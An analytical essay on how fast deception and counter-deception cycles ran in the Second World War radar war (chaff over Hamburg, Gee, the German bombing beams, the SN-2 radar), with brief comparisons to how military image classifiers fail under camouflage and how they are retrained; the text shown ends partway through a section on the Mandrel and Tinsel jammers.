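# How fast deception and counter-deception move: from wartime radar jamming to retrained target classifiers

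## What is a countermeasure cycle, and how is its speed measured?

In a countermeasure cycle, one side deceives the other's sensors, the other side counters the deception, and the first side replaces it with a new one. Engineers went through many such cycles in the radar war of 1940–45. Today the sensor is often a camera with software that detects military vehicles in the image, and it is unclear whether that shortens or lengthens how long a deception works.

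### Radar, jamming and chaff

A radar sends out short pulses of radio energy in a beam and picks up the small part that an object reflects. *General Radar Principles*, a US Navy training text for wartime radar operators, explains how to work out a target's position from that echo. The target's bearing is the direction the antenna points when the echo arrives, and the delay between pulse and echo gives its range. Radio waves travel about 300,000 km a second and have to go out and back, so the range is the speed times the delay, divided by two. An echo that returns after 200 millionths of a second comes from 30 km away. Some sets also measured the angle above the horizon, which gunners needed against aircraft. On the simplest screen, the A scope, the echo appeared as a spike, or "pip", along a line that represented distance. Another kind of screen showed it as a bright spot on a map-like disc.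 The German Würzburg, a radar with a wavelength of about 53 cm, used such measurements to direct guns and searchlights.

Jamming means transmitting radio energy to hide or corrupt the signal that a receiver needs. A radar echo is so faint that a modest transmitter can drown it out, but the jammer has to work on or near the radar's own frequency. The most effective signal was plain noise, which filled the A scope with what operators called "grass" and hid the pip. The jamming travels only one way and weakens with the square of the distance, while the radar's signal has to travel out and back, so the echo weakens with the fourth power. The jammer's advantage therefore shrinks as the two sides approach each other. At half the distance, the echo from a ship or aircraft that carries its own jammer is four times as strong relative to the jamming. According to the US Navy's *Radar Operators' Manual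 Part 3*, the range at which a ship's pip showed through was between 2 and 8 miles.

Chaff, which the British called Window and the Germans Düppel, consists of metal strips that an aircraft drops to make false echoes, so it needs no transmitter. A strip about half as long as the radar's wavelength resonates and reflects far more energy than its size suggests. For the Würzburg radar, that length is a little under 27 cm. According to the Joint Board on Scientific Information Policy's *Electronics Warfare* (1945), the official American account of radar countermeasures, a bundle of several thousand strips weighed less than two ounces and returned an echo like that of one bomber. A trail of bundles hid the real aircraft's echo among false ones.

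Whether the strips fooled a radar operator depended partly on the operator's experience. The strips flutter, so their pips on the screen flicker faster than an aircraft's. They also drift at about two-thirds of the wind's speed, while a bomber flies on. An operator who knew this could look for the pip that kept moving, turn down the receiver's gain (its volume control), or watch the windward edge of the cloud for stragglers. Navy tests indicated that an experienced operator could detect targets through several times the jamming power that stopped a novice. The Navy warned that the enemy had succeeded completely if the operator blamed the equipment and shut it down.

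### Target classifiers

A target classifier is software that finds and names military objects in images or other sensor data. Specialists often reserve "detector" for software that also locates the object, but here "classifier" covers both. Engineers supply labelled images, and a training program adjusts the software's internal numbers until its output matches the labels. Geert De Cubber of the Military Academy of Belgium told the broadcaster RFE/RL in 2026 that such an algorithm learns for itself which colours, patterns, textures and gradients go with which label.

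Training sets can be small. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, used 24 training images for each of 15 classes of military vehicle. Their detectors did substantially worse on real vehicles under foliage, netting or special camouflage sheets. They attribute this partly to visual shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training images but not elsewhere. Labels can also be too broad to show some errors. The *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) merged cars, buses, trucks and tanks into a single "vehicle" class. If paint made a classifier confuse one type of armoured vehicle with another, that scheme would not count it as an error.

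The software draws a box around each candidate object and gives each possible name for it a confidence score. Engineers choose a threshold, and the software discards every candidate that scores below it. With a threshold of 0.5, a truck whose highest score is 0.48 does not appear in the output.

An input is "out of distribution" when it is unlike the classifier's training examples, which makes the classifier's output unreliable. *FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors that can result: the software labels the object as something familiar, or fails to detect it. The paper re-examines a standard benchmark and reports that a detector trained on street scenes produced no prediction for 59% of the images in one set of unfamiliar objects. Those objects belonged to categories the detector had never learned, whereas an oddly painted truck is still a truck,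 so the figure does not estimate how often a detector would miss one. The truck could still be missed in the same way, however. Jamming is usually visible on a radar screen, but a classifier's miss can be a silent failure, one that produces no sign that anything went wrong.

### The five steps of an answer

Whatever the sensor, the fooled side has the same work to do:

1. Noticing that the sensor has stopped giving good results.
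2. Diagnosing the cause.
3. Devising a fix.
4. Producing the fix and testing it.
5. Distributing it to the units in the field.

The German response to GEE, a British navigation system, is unusually well dated and shows how the time in a cycle is divided among its steps. Bomber crews used GEE to fix their position from the timing of radio pulses sent by three ground stations. The Germans had to go through the same steps to counter it as they would for a deception. Stillion and Clark (2015) trace the sequence in *What it Takes to Win*, a study for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments in Washington. The RAF first used GEE on a large scale on 8 March 1942. By the end of that month the Germans had an intact receiver, and by late May they understood its purpose and had identified its transmissions. They first jammed GEE on 4 August, 149 days after the first large-scale use. By 1 December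 they had enough powerful jammers on the air to make it useless over Germany.

Noticing and diagnosing took the Germans about eleven weeks, devising and building a first jammer took another ten, and deploying jammers across the country took seventeen. The boundaries are rough, since engineers surely began some work early, but the longest stage came after the Germans had a working jammer.

The steps do not always follow the order listed. British scientific intelligence suspected a new German bombing beam, the X-Gerät, after an unusually accurate raid on a Spitfire factory in August 1940. Engineers had already modified army radar sets into jammers when the attack on Coventry on 14 November made the beam notorious. Stillion and Clark date the first jamming success to 19 November, at Birmingham. The response time was therefore five days if counted from Coventry, or more than three months if counted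 from the factory raid.

### Useful life, renewal time and residual value

The useful life of a deception is the time from its first use until a response in general use restores more than half of the performance it took away. Suppose a gun battery normally hits 10 targets in 100 and a deception cuts that to 2. The battery has lost 8 hits, so the deception's useful life ends when the response brings the battery back above 6. A prototype that works on one test range does not count, nor does a method that only one skilled crew uses.

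Renewal time runs from that answer until the deceiver has a new working variant in use. If L is the useful life and R the renewal time, one cycle lasts L + R, and the deceiver has a working deception for L/(L + R) of the time. This fraction matters more than the pace. A deception that lasts nine months and takes three months to replace works three-quarters of the time, and so does one that lasts three weeks and takes one week to replace. A deceiver who keeps the next variant in reserve can reduce R to zero.

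By this definition, GEE had a useful life of just under nine months, after 21 months of development. RAF commanders had expected its useful life to be short. In August 1941 they lost a GEE-equipped bomber on only the fourth such mission over Germany, so they stopped the trials and waited until they had receivers for about 30% of the fleet before using GEE again.

The measured speed of a cycle depends on which events start and end the count. Stillion and Clark calculate that the average time to a first countermeasure in the night-bombing war fell from almost three months early on to about 45 days by the start of 1944. This is the best published precedent for measuring cycles, but a first countermeasure comes before the end of a system's useful life, by 119 days in the case of GEE. Stillion and Clark are also inconsistent about when the count starts, using the enemy's discovery of a system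 in one sentence and the system's introduction in the next.

A deception's useful life is the number of months it can keep working, even if each use works only briefly. The Navy told its operators that a false echo exposed after only a few minutes might already have served its purpose.

Residual value is the effect a deception still has after the other side has countered it, such as reduced accuracy or extra effort. The Germans put 13 anti-jamming devices for the Würzburg into service and had 19 more in development when the war ended. According to the Joint Board, on average about half their engineers in ultra-high-frequency radio, some 4,000 people, worked on the problem. The fixes also conflicted, because a set fitted against jamming became vulnerable to chaff and vice versa. Stillion and Clark use the term "virtual attrition" for losses in which a force survives but has to use its strength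 elsewhere. Bomber Command also had such losses, because it assigned about a fifth of its bombers to jamming and other electronic support to keep German defences confused.

### Workarounds, tactics and equipment

The quickest response is an operator's workaround. Because it uses the existing radar set, it can begin on the night of the first attack, and it spreads as fast as operators can tell one another about it or instructors can teach it. Workarounds are limited, however, since adjusting the gain control cannot recover an echo buried in strong noise.

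Commanders can change tactics without waiting for new equipment. German night-fighter units did so within a month of the first large chaff raids, on Hamburg in July 1943. But a change of tactics can expose aircrews to other dangers. Over North Vietnam in 1965–68, American pilots flew low to escape the SA-2, a guided missile that could not engage low targets. This brought them within range of anti-aircraft guns. Guns accounted for 457 of the 805 aircraft lost and missiles for 109.

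New equipment usually takes longest, and how long depends on what industry can already make. In February 1943 the Germans captured a British H2S bombing radar, which used a much shorter wavelength than any they could generate at high power. Receivers that let night fighters home in on H2S transmissions reached combat units seven months later, in September. A German radar on the same band took until April 1945.

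Retraining a classifier counts as a change of equipment, even though it requires no new hardware, because engineers must still make, test and install the new version. The closest thing to turning a knob is lowering the confidence threshold. This recovers some of the missed vehicles but lets in more false alarms, and it doesn't help with vehicles that the software confidently misidentifies. A person looking at the same picture may need no fix. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that a human easily sees through the stripes Russian forces painted on trucks in 2026.

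### Loss rates as evidence

Judging when a response to a countermeasure has restored most of the lost performance requires a measure of performance, which for the air war is usually the share of bombers lost. This is a poor measure because losses also depend on the conditions of each raid. Cloud hampers searchlights, moonlight helps fighter pilots, a longer route gives the defence more time, and a larger force may overwhelm it. The Joint Board conceded that valid conclusions became increasingly hard to draw after the first raids, since no two attacks took place under the same conditions.

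Nightly loss rates also vary by chance. In mid-1943 Bomber Command was losing about 5% of its aircraft on a typical night, or 37 or 38 out of 750 bombers. Even if nothing changed and each loss were independent, the nightly figure would usually fall between about 25 and 50, or 3.4% to 6.6%. Real losses came in clusters, which widens the spread, so a fall from 5% to 4% on a single night is no evidence that a deception worked.

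Averaging over months reduces the effect of chance but does less to account for other changes during those months. In his official despatch, Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, described loss rates that fell with each new countermeasure and rose as the Germans found ways to counter it. A countermeasure cycle should produce this pattern. But the largest jamming effort came in September 1944, when the German defences were collapsing as Allied armies crossed France and Belgium, and Harris declined to say how many bombers jamming had saved. The historian Alfred Price has put the number at 1,000. Both judgements appear in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003), where Price also says that analysing electronic combat means deducing why things did not happen. His example is Knickebein, an earlier German bombing beam. British jamming never hid its signals, but German crews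 stopped using it because they feared that night fighters would be waiting along the beam.

Some precise-looking figures are calculations. The Joint Board credited countermeasures with saving roughly 450 American bombers based in England between September 1944 and May 1945. Anti-aircraft fire brought down 150 in 30,000 sorties through cloud during that period. The estimate of bombers saved depends on German personnel questioned after the war, who indicated that radar-directed fire had fallen to 25% of its normal effect. At full effect, the guns would therefore have destroyed 600.

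Comparing aircraft within one raid is better, because they all fly in the same weather. When American bombers first carried the Carpet jammer, over Bremen in October 1943, the aircraft with it suffered less than half the losses of those without it. But the jammers were all in two bombardment groups, and a group's place in the formation affects its risk.

Dates are more reliable than loss rates, which also vary with the weather. The known dates of events such as the capture of a receiver or the first night of jamming can establish when a deception's useful life began and when the other side responded. Loss data are still needed to judge whether that response restored most of what the deception had taken away.

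## How quickly did German defenders adapt to chaff?

Some parts of the German defence adapted to chaff faster than others. The RAF first dropped chaff on the night of 24/25 July 1943, during a raid on Hamburg. Three days later German controllers had a new way of directing night fighters, and within a month the RAF lost about 7% of the bombers it sent on a single raid. The fighters did not get new radars until the winter, and the anti-aircraft guns still had not recovered in March 1944.

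### Why both sides held chaff back

The RAF and the Luftwaffe both knew about chaff long before either dropped it, and each feared that the other would copy it. The RAF had tested its chaff and had it ready by early 1942, according to *Operation Gomorrah* (Grant, 2007). The Chiefs of Staff approved its use that April, but opponents then delayed it for more than a year. Jack Furner, an RAF navigator at the time, listed these opponents in a talk to the Royal Air Force Historical Society. Fighter Command didn't want to risk the Germans copying chaff until it had evidence that a new night-fighter radar could distinguish chaff from aircraft. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, and Herbert Morrison, the Home Secretary, also had doubts, and the invasion of Sicily caused a further delay in 1943.

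Harris thought the secrecy pointless, because two evenly matched industrial nations were likely to have the same ideas. By mid-1943 the German bomber force was also too weak to make much use of chaff if Germany copied it. At a meeting on 15 July, Churchill took responsibility for using chaff, and the Chiefs of Staff estimated that the RAF would have saved 286 bombers if it had started on 1 April. This is exactly a third of the 858 bombers lost since that date, so the Chiefs seem simply to have assumed that chaff would have saved one in three. The RAF would also have needed enough strips, and in early April factories were making too few, in the wrong size.

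Harris was right that the Germans already had the idea. *Düppel considerations*, an online study of German radar records, summarises a wartime timetable of their work, which the radar historian Fritz Trenkle dated to about December 1943:

- On 19 January 1942 a conference of professors discussed how to counter chaff.
- On 22 August a radar specialist named Hoffmann-Heyden pointed out that chaff could jam radar. The timetable gives the year as 1941, but the entry stands between two from 1942, so this is probably a typing error.
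- On 29 October 1942 a section of the air ministry called for immediate action against chaff.
- On 10 December 1942 Hans Plendl, who was in charge of high-frequency research, received an order to start work on counters.
- On 6 January 1943 the test station at Werneuchen reported on chaff and recommended looking into a method based on the Doppler effect.

These entries do not fit a well-known story about Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe (the German air force). O'Dell, in *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, writes that Göring was horrified by the results of German chaff trials in 1942 and forbade all further experiments, even those meant to find a counter. A ban that strict cannot have lasted through 1942, because Göring's own ministry demanded counters in October. He may have imposed it earlier in the year and then relented, or banned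 only trials that might have given the secret away. The RAF Museum's catalogue entry *Bundle of Window* gives a milder version, in which the Germans decided not to pursue chaff for fear of handing the British a tool. That is compatible with orders to prepare a defence. The timetable may also be biased, because if Trenkle's date is right, it dates from after Hamburg, when officials had reason to show that they had acted in good time.

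Disorganisation explains the slow progress at least as well as a ban does. According to the military history site Weapons and Warfare, Germany in 1942 had a tenth of Britain's research capacity in radar, spread over more than 100 small institutes. Even in July 1943 it was unclear who in the Luftwaffe was responsible for high-frequency research. A national office for it, under Plendl, opened on 16 July, eight days before the Hamburg raid. The timetable has no entry at all between 6 January and that raid. The title of a research contract from 1943, the DFG's *Investigation into the fundamental possibilities of protecting ground radar installations*, suggests that some of the work was still at an early stage. (The DFG is Germany's research funding organisation, which keeps the record.)

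When the strips fell, German engineers already knew what they were and had a method in mind for countering them, but they had no device that units could use.

### The Hamburg raids

Until July 1943 most German night fighters worked within the Himmelbett ("four-poster bed") system, which divided the approaches to Germany into boxes about 20 miles wide. In each box a long-range Freya radar gave early warning. One large Würzburg radar then tracked a bomber and another tracked a fighter, while a ground controller directed the pilot by radio. At close range the crew searched for the bomber by eye or with their own Lichtenstein radar. Guns and searchlights also depended on the Würzburg. The Lichtenstein's wavelength of 61 cm was close enough to the Würzburg's 53 cm for chaff strips of a single length to disturb both.

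On the first night, 791 bombers took off for Hamburg. According to O'Dell, 746 of them dropped 92 million strips of chaff. At 2,000 strips to a bundle and one bundle a minute, that is about an hour's supply for each aircraft. Alfred Price has calculated that the chaff made the force look like 11,000 bombers on German radar, which fits if each bundle's echo lasted about 15 minutes. Bomber crews saw searchlights waving aimlessly, and British listeners heard the German controllers grow frantic over the radio. Gunners who could no longer aim by radar switched to barrage fire, which fills a block of sky with shells in the hope of a hit.

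The RAF lost 12 aircraft that night, a loss rate of 1.5%. Grant gives a rate of about 6% for previous attacks on Hamburg, which is a safer baseline than the 7.2% lost in a single raid in similar weather a year earlier, in July 1942. It is also fairer than an average for all of Germany, because bombers could reach Hamburg over the North Sea and avoid most of the defences on land.

The second raid, on 27/28 July, lost 17 aircraft (2.2%), and the third, on 29/30 July, lost 27 (3.6%). The loss rate on the fourth, on 2/3 August, was 4.1%. The rise from 17 to 27 could easily be luck, but the rise from 12 on the first raid to 27 on the third is less likely to be. If the forces were similar in size and losses were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in forty. Real losses came in clusters, so such a gap would occur somewhat more often by chance. The fourth raid is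 little help because the crews met a massive thunderstorm over the target, and the 4.1% figure does not separate losses to the storm from losses to guns and fighters.

### New tactics within a month

The Germans first changed their tactics during the second Hamburg raid, on 27/28 July. According to Weapons and Warfare, fighter controllers began broadcasting a running commentary that told all the fighter crews where the bombers were and where they were heading, and the crews went looking for them. The controllers did not need a radar that could pick out a single aircraft for this. The Freya radar had a wavelength of more than 2 m, so strips this short hardly affected it, though British transmitters often jammed it. O'Dell points out that the long cloud of false echoes that hid each bomber also showed the route of the whole stream.

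Another tactic, Wilde Sau ("wild boar"), was already in use. Pilots of single-engined day fighters flew over the target itself and looked for bombers by the light of searchlights and fires. A small unit under Hajo Herrmann began these missions in June 1943. Weapons and Warfare reports that Herrmann and eleven other pilots shot down 12 bombers over Cologne on 3 July. Göring promptly authorised a full wing, and Weapons and Warfare describes the method as a successful last resort after 25 July. Much of the Germans' speed in adapting was therefore luck, because they had devised and tested this tactic three weeks before they needed it.

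Wilde Sau was hard to sustain. The aircraft had no equipment for blind flying, so a pilot above cloud had to find a gap to land through or bale out. These losses also hurt the day fighters, because some Wilde Sau groups borrowed aircraft from them. Josef Schmid, who had commanded the corps to which both forces belonged, reports in *The Employment of the German Luftwaffe Against the Allies in the West* (1954) that high losses in the single-engined night units in January 1944 left the day-fighter force less able to operate.

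Furner told the Royal Air Force Historical Society that radar operators got used to separating real echoes from false ones by their speed. They learned this gradually, so the workaround has no single date.

The more lasting tactic was Zahme Sau ("tame boar"). Controllers used the running commentary to guide twin-engined night fighters into the bomber stream far from the target, and the crews flew along with it and attacked for as long as they could. O'Dell dates the tactic's first large-scale use to 17/18 August, 24 days after the first chaff raid. That night the RAF bombed the rocket research station at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast and lost 40 of about 600 aircraft, or nearly 7%.

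For these tactics to work every night, controllers needed a picture of the air over the whole country, whereas each Himmelbett box had needed little more than a picture of its own area. gyges.dk's *Luftwaffe night fighter control methods* describes how the Germans rebuilt their control system over the three months after Hamburg. They merged the reporting networks for day and night fighting and moved control of interceptions from the radar sites to divisional headquarters, where staff plotted the raid on a huge vertical map. Plotted positions could be ten minutes out of date, and a bomber stream flying at 350 km/h covers almost 60 km in that time. That error was tolerable for steering fighters towards a long stream but too large for finding one aircraft. The site describes this reorganisation as probably more important to the German recovery than Wilde Sau, which has had more attention.

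General Josef Kammhuber also lost his command because of the change. He had built up the night-fighter force around close radar control and had kept asking for more radars. O'Dell's essay dates his dismissal to November 1942, but the dismissal followed the Hamburg raids, so the year must be 1943. The handover had begun by 25 September 1943, when Schmid attended a conference as corps commander and Kammhuber attended as the general still in charge of night fighters.

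### Anti-chaff devices for the Würzburg

The new tactics did not help the gunners, who still needed to know exactly where a bomber was, so engineers tried to make the Würzburg radar distinguish aircraft from chaff. *Düppel considerations* dates a demonstration of one device, Würzlaus, at Werneuchen to 10 August 1943, 17 days after the first chaff raid. But the same test station had recommended investigating the method on 6 January, seven months before the demonstration. On 11 September engineers demonstrated an improved Würzlaus together with a device called Nürnberg.

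Würzlaus used the Doppler effect, the change in frequency of a wave reflected by something moving towards or away from the radar. The change is 2v/λ, where v is the speed along the line of sight and λ is the wavelength. For a radar with a 53 cm wavelength, a bomber approaching at 100 metres a second changes the frequency by about 377 cycles a second. Chaff drifting towards the radar at 10 metres a second changes it by only about 38.

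Detecting a change of a few hundred cycles in a signal of about 560 million is difficult. An ordinary Würzburg started each pulse at a random point in the wave, so its echoes had no steady reference. The German solution, described in the wartime American articles transcribed in *RCM (also known ECM) versus Wurzburg (Würzburg)*, was to lock the transmitter to a small oscillator so that every pulse had the same phase. The receiver could then compare each echo with the oscillator. Every time an aircraft moves half a wavelength, about 27 cm, its echo falls out of step with the reference and comes back into step. The aircraft's pip therefore pulsed hundreds of times a second, much faster than the pips of the strips. The method detects only speed along the line of sight, so a bomber crossing in front of the radar produces no change. A strong wind also makes the strips look more like aircraft.

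Nürnberg detected aircraft by their propellers, which make the radar echo rise and fall slightly as they turn. A three-bladed propeller turning 1,000 times a minute produces 50 such changes a second. The device turned these changes into a tone, which the operator could listen for in a selected short slice of range. A slice that contained only chaff produced no such tone. The tone revealed an aircraft even when it was crossing the beam, but the operator still had to measure its position among the false echoes.

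Both devices shortened the radar's range, and the Allies at first thought this made the devices ineffective. But prisoners captured in Normandy in 1944 said they were of real value. By then nearly all the small Würzburgs around Cherbourg had one or more of the anti-jamming modifications. The devices must therefore have reached units between the autumn of 1943 and the summer of 1944, but the exact date is unknown. The evidence for the summer 1944 limit comes from only one heavily defended area on the invasion coast.

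### SN-2 and the winter losses

The Germans had a simpler solution for the night fighters. They replaced the earlier Lichtenstein radar with the SN-2, which the strips hardly affected. Its wavelength was about 3.3 m, so a strip would have had to be about 1.65 m long to resonate with it. The strips dropped over Hamburg were less than a fifth of that length and reflected very little of its signal. The RAF would have needed much longer strips to blind the SN-2, and it did not yet know the radar existed. The drawbacks of the longer wavelength were that it required larger aerials and separated objects less well.

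O'Dell writes that most night fighters carried SN-2 by early 1944, about six months after Hamburg. British losses on raids over Germany rose over the same period, averaging 4.1% in November 1943, 4.4% in December and 6.3% in January. The simple average of these three figures is 4.9%, and RAF studies had concluded that losing 5% over three months would reduce a bomber force's effectiveness to an unacceptable level. On the worst raid in January, against Magdeburg, Bomber Command lost 8.8% of its aircraft. It then suspended major operations for two weeks, and by late February Harris had withdrawn about a third of the heavy bombers, the older and more vulnerable types, from raids on Germany.

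SN-2 was one of several reasons for the increase. German crews were also homing on the radars that British bombers carried, and many fighters had new guns that fired upwards into the bombers. But bad weather sometimes grounded the fighters. It accounts for four of the nine raids that winter on which losses stayed below 5%, so the monthly averages understate how dangerous the fighters had become when they could fly.

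Bomber Command's worst night is weak evidence about SN-2 or chaff, because German fighters could have found the bomber stream even with poor radar. On 30/31 March 1944 Bomber Command sent 795 aircraft to Nuremberg and lost 95, or 11.9%. The sky was clear, the bombers left visible vapour trails, and the German controllers ignored a diversion over the North Sea.

### How long did chaff work?

The German answers took anything from no time at all to most of a year:

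| German answer | Date | Time since the first chaff raid |
|---|---|---|
| Wilde Sau | In use since June 1943 | None |
| Running commentary | 27/28 July 1943 | 3 days |
| Würzlaus demonstrated | 10 August 1943 | 17 days |
| Zahme Sau used in strength | 17/18 August 1943 | 24 days |
| Nürnberg demonstrated | 11 September 1943 | 7 weeks |
| Control system rebuilt | About late October 1943 | 3 months |
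| SN-2 in most night fighters | Early 1944 | About 6 months |
| Anti-jamming devices on nearly all small Würzburgs near Cherbourg | By mid-1944 | Up to 11 months |

Loss rates give a rough estimate of when chaff's useful life ended against the German defence as a whole. Bomber Command lost 4.7% of the aircraft it sent out in the Battle of the Ruhr, the campaign before Hamburg, and 2.4% over the first three Hamburg raids. Chaff's useful life ends when the loss rate climbs halfway back, to about 3.5%. On major raids over Germany after those three and until mid-November, the rate was about 4.4%.

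So the defence as a whole had largely recovered by the autumn of 1943. The Peenemünde raid suggests it recovered within about a month, although a single raid cannot prove this. Some of the apparent recovery may also be due to distance. Many of the autumn raids went deeper into Germany than those on the Ruhr, which gave fighters more time to attack and would have raised losses anyway.

Better radar contributed little to the German defenders' recovery in the first month. Chaff worked against the fighters' radar for about six months, until the SN-2 radar became common, and after eight months it was still working against the radars that aimed the guns.

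### What chaff was still worth in 1944

In late 1943 the Germans doubled the number of their heavy anti-aircraft batteries, and the RAF flew more night sorties. Both changes should have led the guns to shoot down more bombers, but the number barely rose. Over a similar period, German fighters shot down 2.7 bombers for every one that fell to the guns, so the guns accounted for about 27% of these losses.

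On 24/25 March 1944, very strong winds on the way to Berlin scattered the bombers and their chaff, showing how much chaff was still limiting German radar-directed guns. O'Dell attributes 50 of the 72 bombers lost (69%) to those guns. The missing chaff can't explain all of the difference, because the wind also broke up the bomber stream, and a lone bomber off its route is an easier target for a gun battery. Still, this was eight months after Hamburg and more than six after the demonstrations of Würzlaus and Nürnberg. If those devices had restored the guns' accuracy through chaff, losing the chaff would have made much less difference.

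Chaff remained useful enough that the RAF kept dropping it on every flight until the end of the war. According to Furner, this took 1 billion strips a month, enough for about eleven raids the size of the first. Chaff also disrupted later German radars. The Jagdschloss, a ground radar introduced in 1944 to search in all directions, was often useless around the Alps when Allied aircraft dropped large amounts of chaff there.

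### Was German industry too busy to answer?

After the war Kammhuber said that the British had chosen exactly the right moment to start using chaff. If they had used it earlier, he thought, German industry could probably have built a large number of radars immune to it. By July 1943 industry was fully occupied, partly with the V-2 rocket, and had hardly any capacity left for the air war. Weapons and Warfare endorses this judgement.

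Low radar output was certainly a problem. Factories made only 40 Freyas in September 1943, and several branches of the Luftwaffe were competing for them. The Germans calculated that they needed 125 Jagdschloss radars to cover their territory, but had only 15 in operation when the war ended. The same shortage would help explain why most night fighters had a new radar within six months while gun batteries waited longer for modifications that engineers had already demonstrated. The night-fighter force had only 376 crews in March 1944, and industry could make a few hundred radars, but re-equipping every gun battery in Germany was a much larger job.

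The rest of Kammhuber's argument is weaker. If Furner is right that Hitler signed the V-2 production order only after the Hamburg raids, the V-2 can't explain much about the state of industry in July 1943. Factories may have had more spare capacity in 1942, but research was in worse shape. The number of scientists and engineers in high-frequency work rose above 3,000 only after the middle of 1943, helped by a campaign to bring back about 1,500 scientists from the front. The Germans also put no countermeasure into service in the nine months between the air ministry's call for immediate action and the first chaff raid. An attack in 1942 might have produced more urgency than a memorandum did, but Kammhuber offers no evidence that it would have. He also had a reason to blame the factories, since chaff had ruined the system he had built.

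A better case for the timing rests on British industry. Bomber Command had 88 four-engined bombers in January 1942 and 978 by July 1943. A month of confusion in the German defences would have helped the smaller force far less, even if the Germans had taken just as long to recover.

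## How quickly did the jammers and deceivers answer back?

The British took anywhere from a few days to more than eight months to reply to a German change, and they had some replies ready beforehand. German reply times varied just as widely. The table includes navigation systems as well as deceptions.

| Move | Reply | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| RAF aircraft detects Knickebein, 21 June 1940 | British jamming unit ready, August 1940 | 2 months |
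| Germans use X-Gerät, by August 1940 | First effective British jamming, December 1940 | About 4 months |
| RAF uses Gee on a large scale, 8 March 1942 | Germans start jamming it, 4 August 1942 | 149 days |
| Germans make Gee useless over Germany, 1 December 1942 | RAF introduces a new Gee frequency, 24/25 July 1943 | Nearly 8 months |
| RAF uses Mandrel and Tinsel, 6/7 December 1942 | Germans raise radio power and change radar frequencies | No firm date |
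| RAF uses Oboe, December 1942 | Germans jam it effectively, January 1944 | About 13 months |
| Germans capture an H2S radar, February 1943 | Night fighters carry Naxos, between September 1943 and January 1944 | 7 to 11 months |
| Germans start the running commentary, 27/28 July 1943 | Special Tinsel, late August 1943 | About a month |
| Running commentary, as above | Airborne Cigar, 7/8 October 1943 | 10 weeks |
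| Running commentary, as above | Corona, 22/23 October 1943 | 12 weeks |
| Germans send orders as music, autumn 1943 | Dartboard, December 1943 | At most 4 months |
| Germans home on Monica with Flensburg, from about November 1943 | RAF removes Monica, after 13 July 1944 | At least 8 months |
| Germans jam Oboe effectively, January 1944 | RAF switches to new wavelengths, January 1944 | Almost none |
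| Most German night fighters carry SN-2, early 1944 | RAF drops matching chaff, July 1944 | About 6 months |
| SN-2, as above | RAF uses the Piperack jammer, October 1944 | About 9 months |

### Knickebein and X-Gerät

The date a jammer went on the air does not prove that it worked. The German bombing beams of 1940 show how large the difference between transmitting and jamming effectively can be.

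A Knickebein station sent out two radio beams, one carrying Morse dots and the other Morse dashes. In the narrow lane where they overlapped, the pilot heard a steady note. The crew flew along this lane and dropped their bombs where a second lane crossed it. They could use the receiver that German bombers already carried for landing in bad weather.

Churchill ordered a jamming organisation to be set up, and it was ready in two months. Its engineers first converted hospital diathermy sets, which heat the body with radio waves, into transmitters of about 150 watts. They then built a 500-watt jammer called Aspirin. Both types of jammer sent extra dashes, so that a pilot in the correct lane would still hear dashes and keep turning.

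R. V. Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence, was confident that the jamming had worked. In a 1947 lecture, reprinted in the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*, he said that the jammers upset the beams and that many bombs meant for London fell in open country. Alfred Price disagreed in a talk to the Royal Air Force Historical Society. Aspirin spread its 500 watts in all directions, while Knickebein concentrated the same power with an aerial 315 feet across. German crews told Price that they could usually hear the beam quite easily. They stopped using it because they feared night fighters.

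Only one unit, Kampfgruppe 100, used X-Gerät, a more accurate system. The bomber followed one beam and crossed three others on the way to the target. A clock measured its speed between the last two, and the equipment then released the bombs automatically. The British jammer, Bromide, entered service in mid-November 1940. It was probably on the right frequency, but it used Knickebein's tone of 1,500 cycles a second instead of X-Gerät's 2,000, so filters in the German receivers removed it. A Bromide on the bombers' approach to Coventry on 14 November made no difference.

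The British found the error by examining equipment from a Kampfgruppe 100 aircraft that crashed late in November, according to notes that the CIA printed with Jones's lecture. That date is hard to reconcile with Stillion and Clark's date of 19 November for the first jamming success. Jones said the system was finally countered in January 1941. No later raid caused damage as concentrated as the raid on Coventry did, so it was reasonable to think that the corrected jammer worked.

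Price thought so too, until he attended a Kampfgruppe 100 reunion. He described the jamming to half a dozen former radio operators, and none remembered hearing it. Hubert Langerfeld, who had been responsible for setting up the beams, explained that the unit turned on false beams early to give the British something to jam, and usually turned on the real ones only a few minutes before the first bombers reached the target.

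Price supplemented a few veterans' decades-old memories, which would be weak evidence on their own, with the unit's raid reports. He found effective jamming on only four occasions: once in December 1940, once in March 1941 and twice in May 1941. He attributes the damage at Coventry to a clear sky, a full moon, old timbered buildings and weak gun defences. Later targets rarely combined all four, and Kampfgruppe 100 usually had only about ten aircraft to mark them. Jamming therefore probably never ended X-Gerät's useful life. Most of the German bomber force left for the Soviet front in June 1941.

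### Gee

The jamming of Gee is less doubtful because the affected crews reported it themselves. Jack Furner, who was flying as a navigator in mid-1943, recalled that the Germans were jamming it long before the bombers reached their targets.

Early in 1942, Gee could give a crew's position to within two miles at up to 400 miles. The jamming that began in August spoiled this accuracy over occupied Europe, but O'Dell writes that Gee remained good enough to keep the bombers together in a stream. A concentrated stream could overwhelm the defences along its route. On 30 May 1942, Gee had allowed the RAF to send three waves over Cologne within 150 minutes, whereas earlier raids had lasted more than seven hours. The waves lost 4.8%, 4.1% and 1.9% of their aircraft in turn, which suggests that the defenders were increasingly unable to cope.

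The RAF introduced a new Gee frequency during the Hamburg raids of July 1943. Gee had been useful for 268 days and then took 235 days to renew, so it worked properly for 53% of that cycle. According to Furner, the new frequency reduced the effects of jamming only temporarily. The long renewal time makes the British look slower than they were, because by January 1943 they had two other systems, Oboe and H2S, and less reason to hurry.

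### Mandrel and Tinsel

The RAF began jamming the German night defences on 6/7 December 1942, during a raid on Mannheim. Mandrel transmitted noise against the long-range warning radars, including Freya, from sets in the bombers and in Defiant aircraft circling over the North Sea. Tinsel disrupted the radio link between ground controllers and night fighters. To use it, a bomber's radio operator tuned to the controller's frequency and broadcast the engine's roar from a microphone in an engine compartment.

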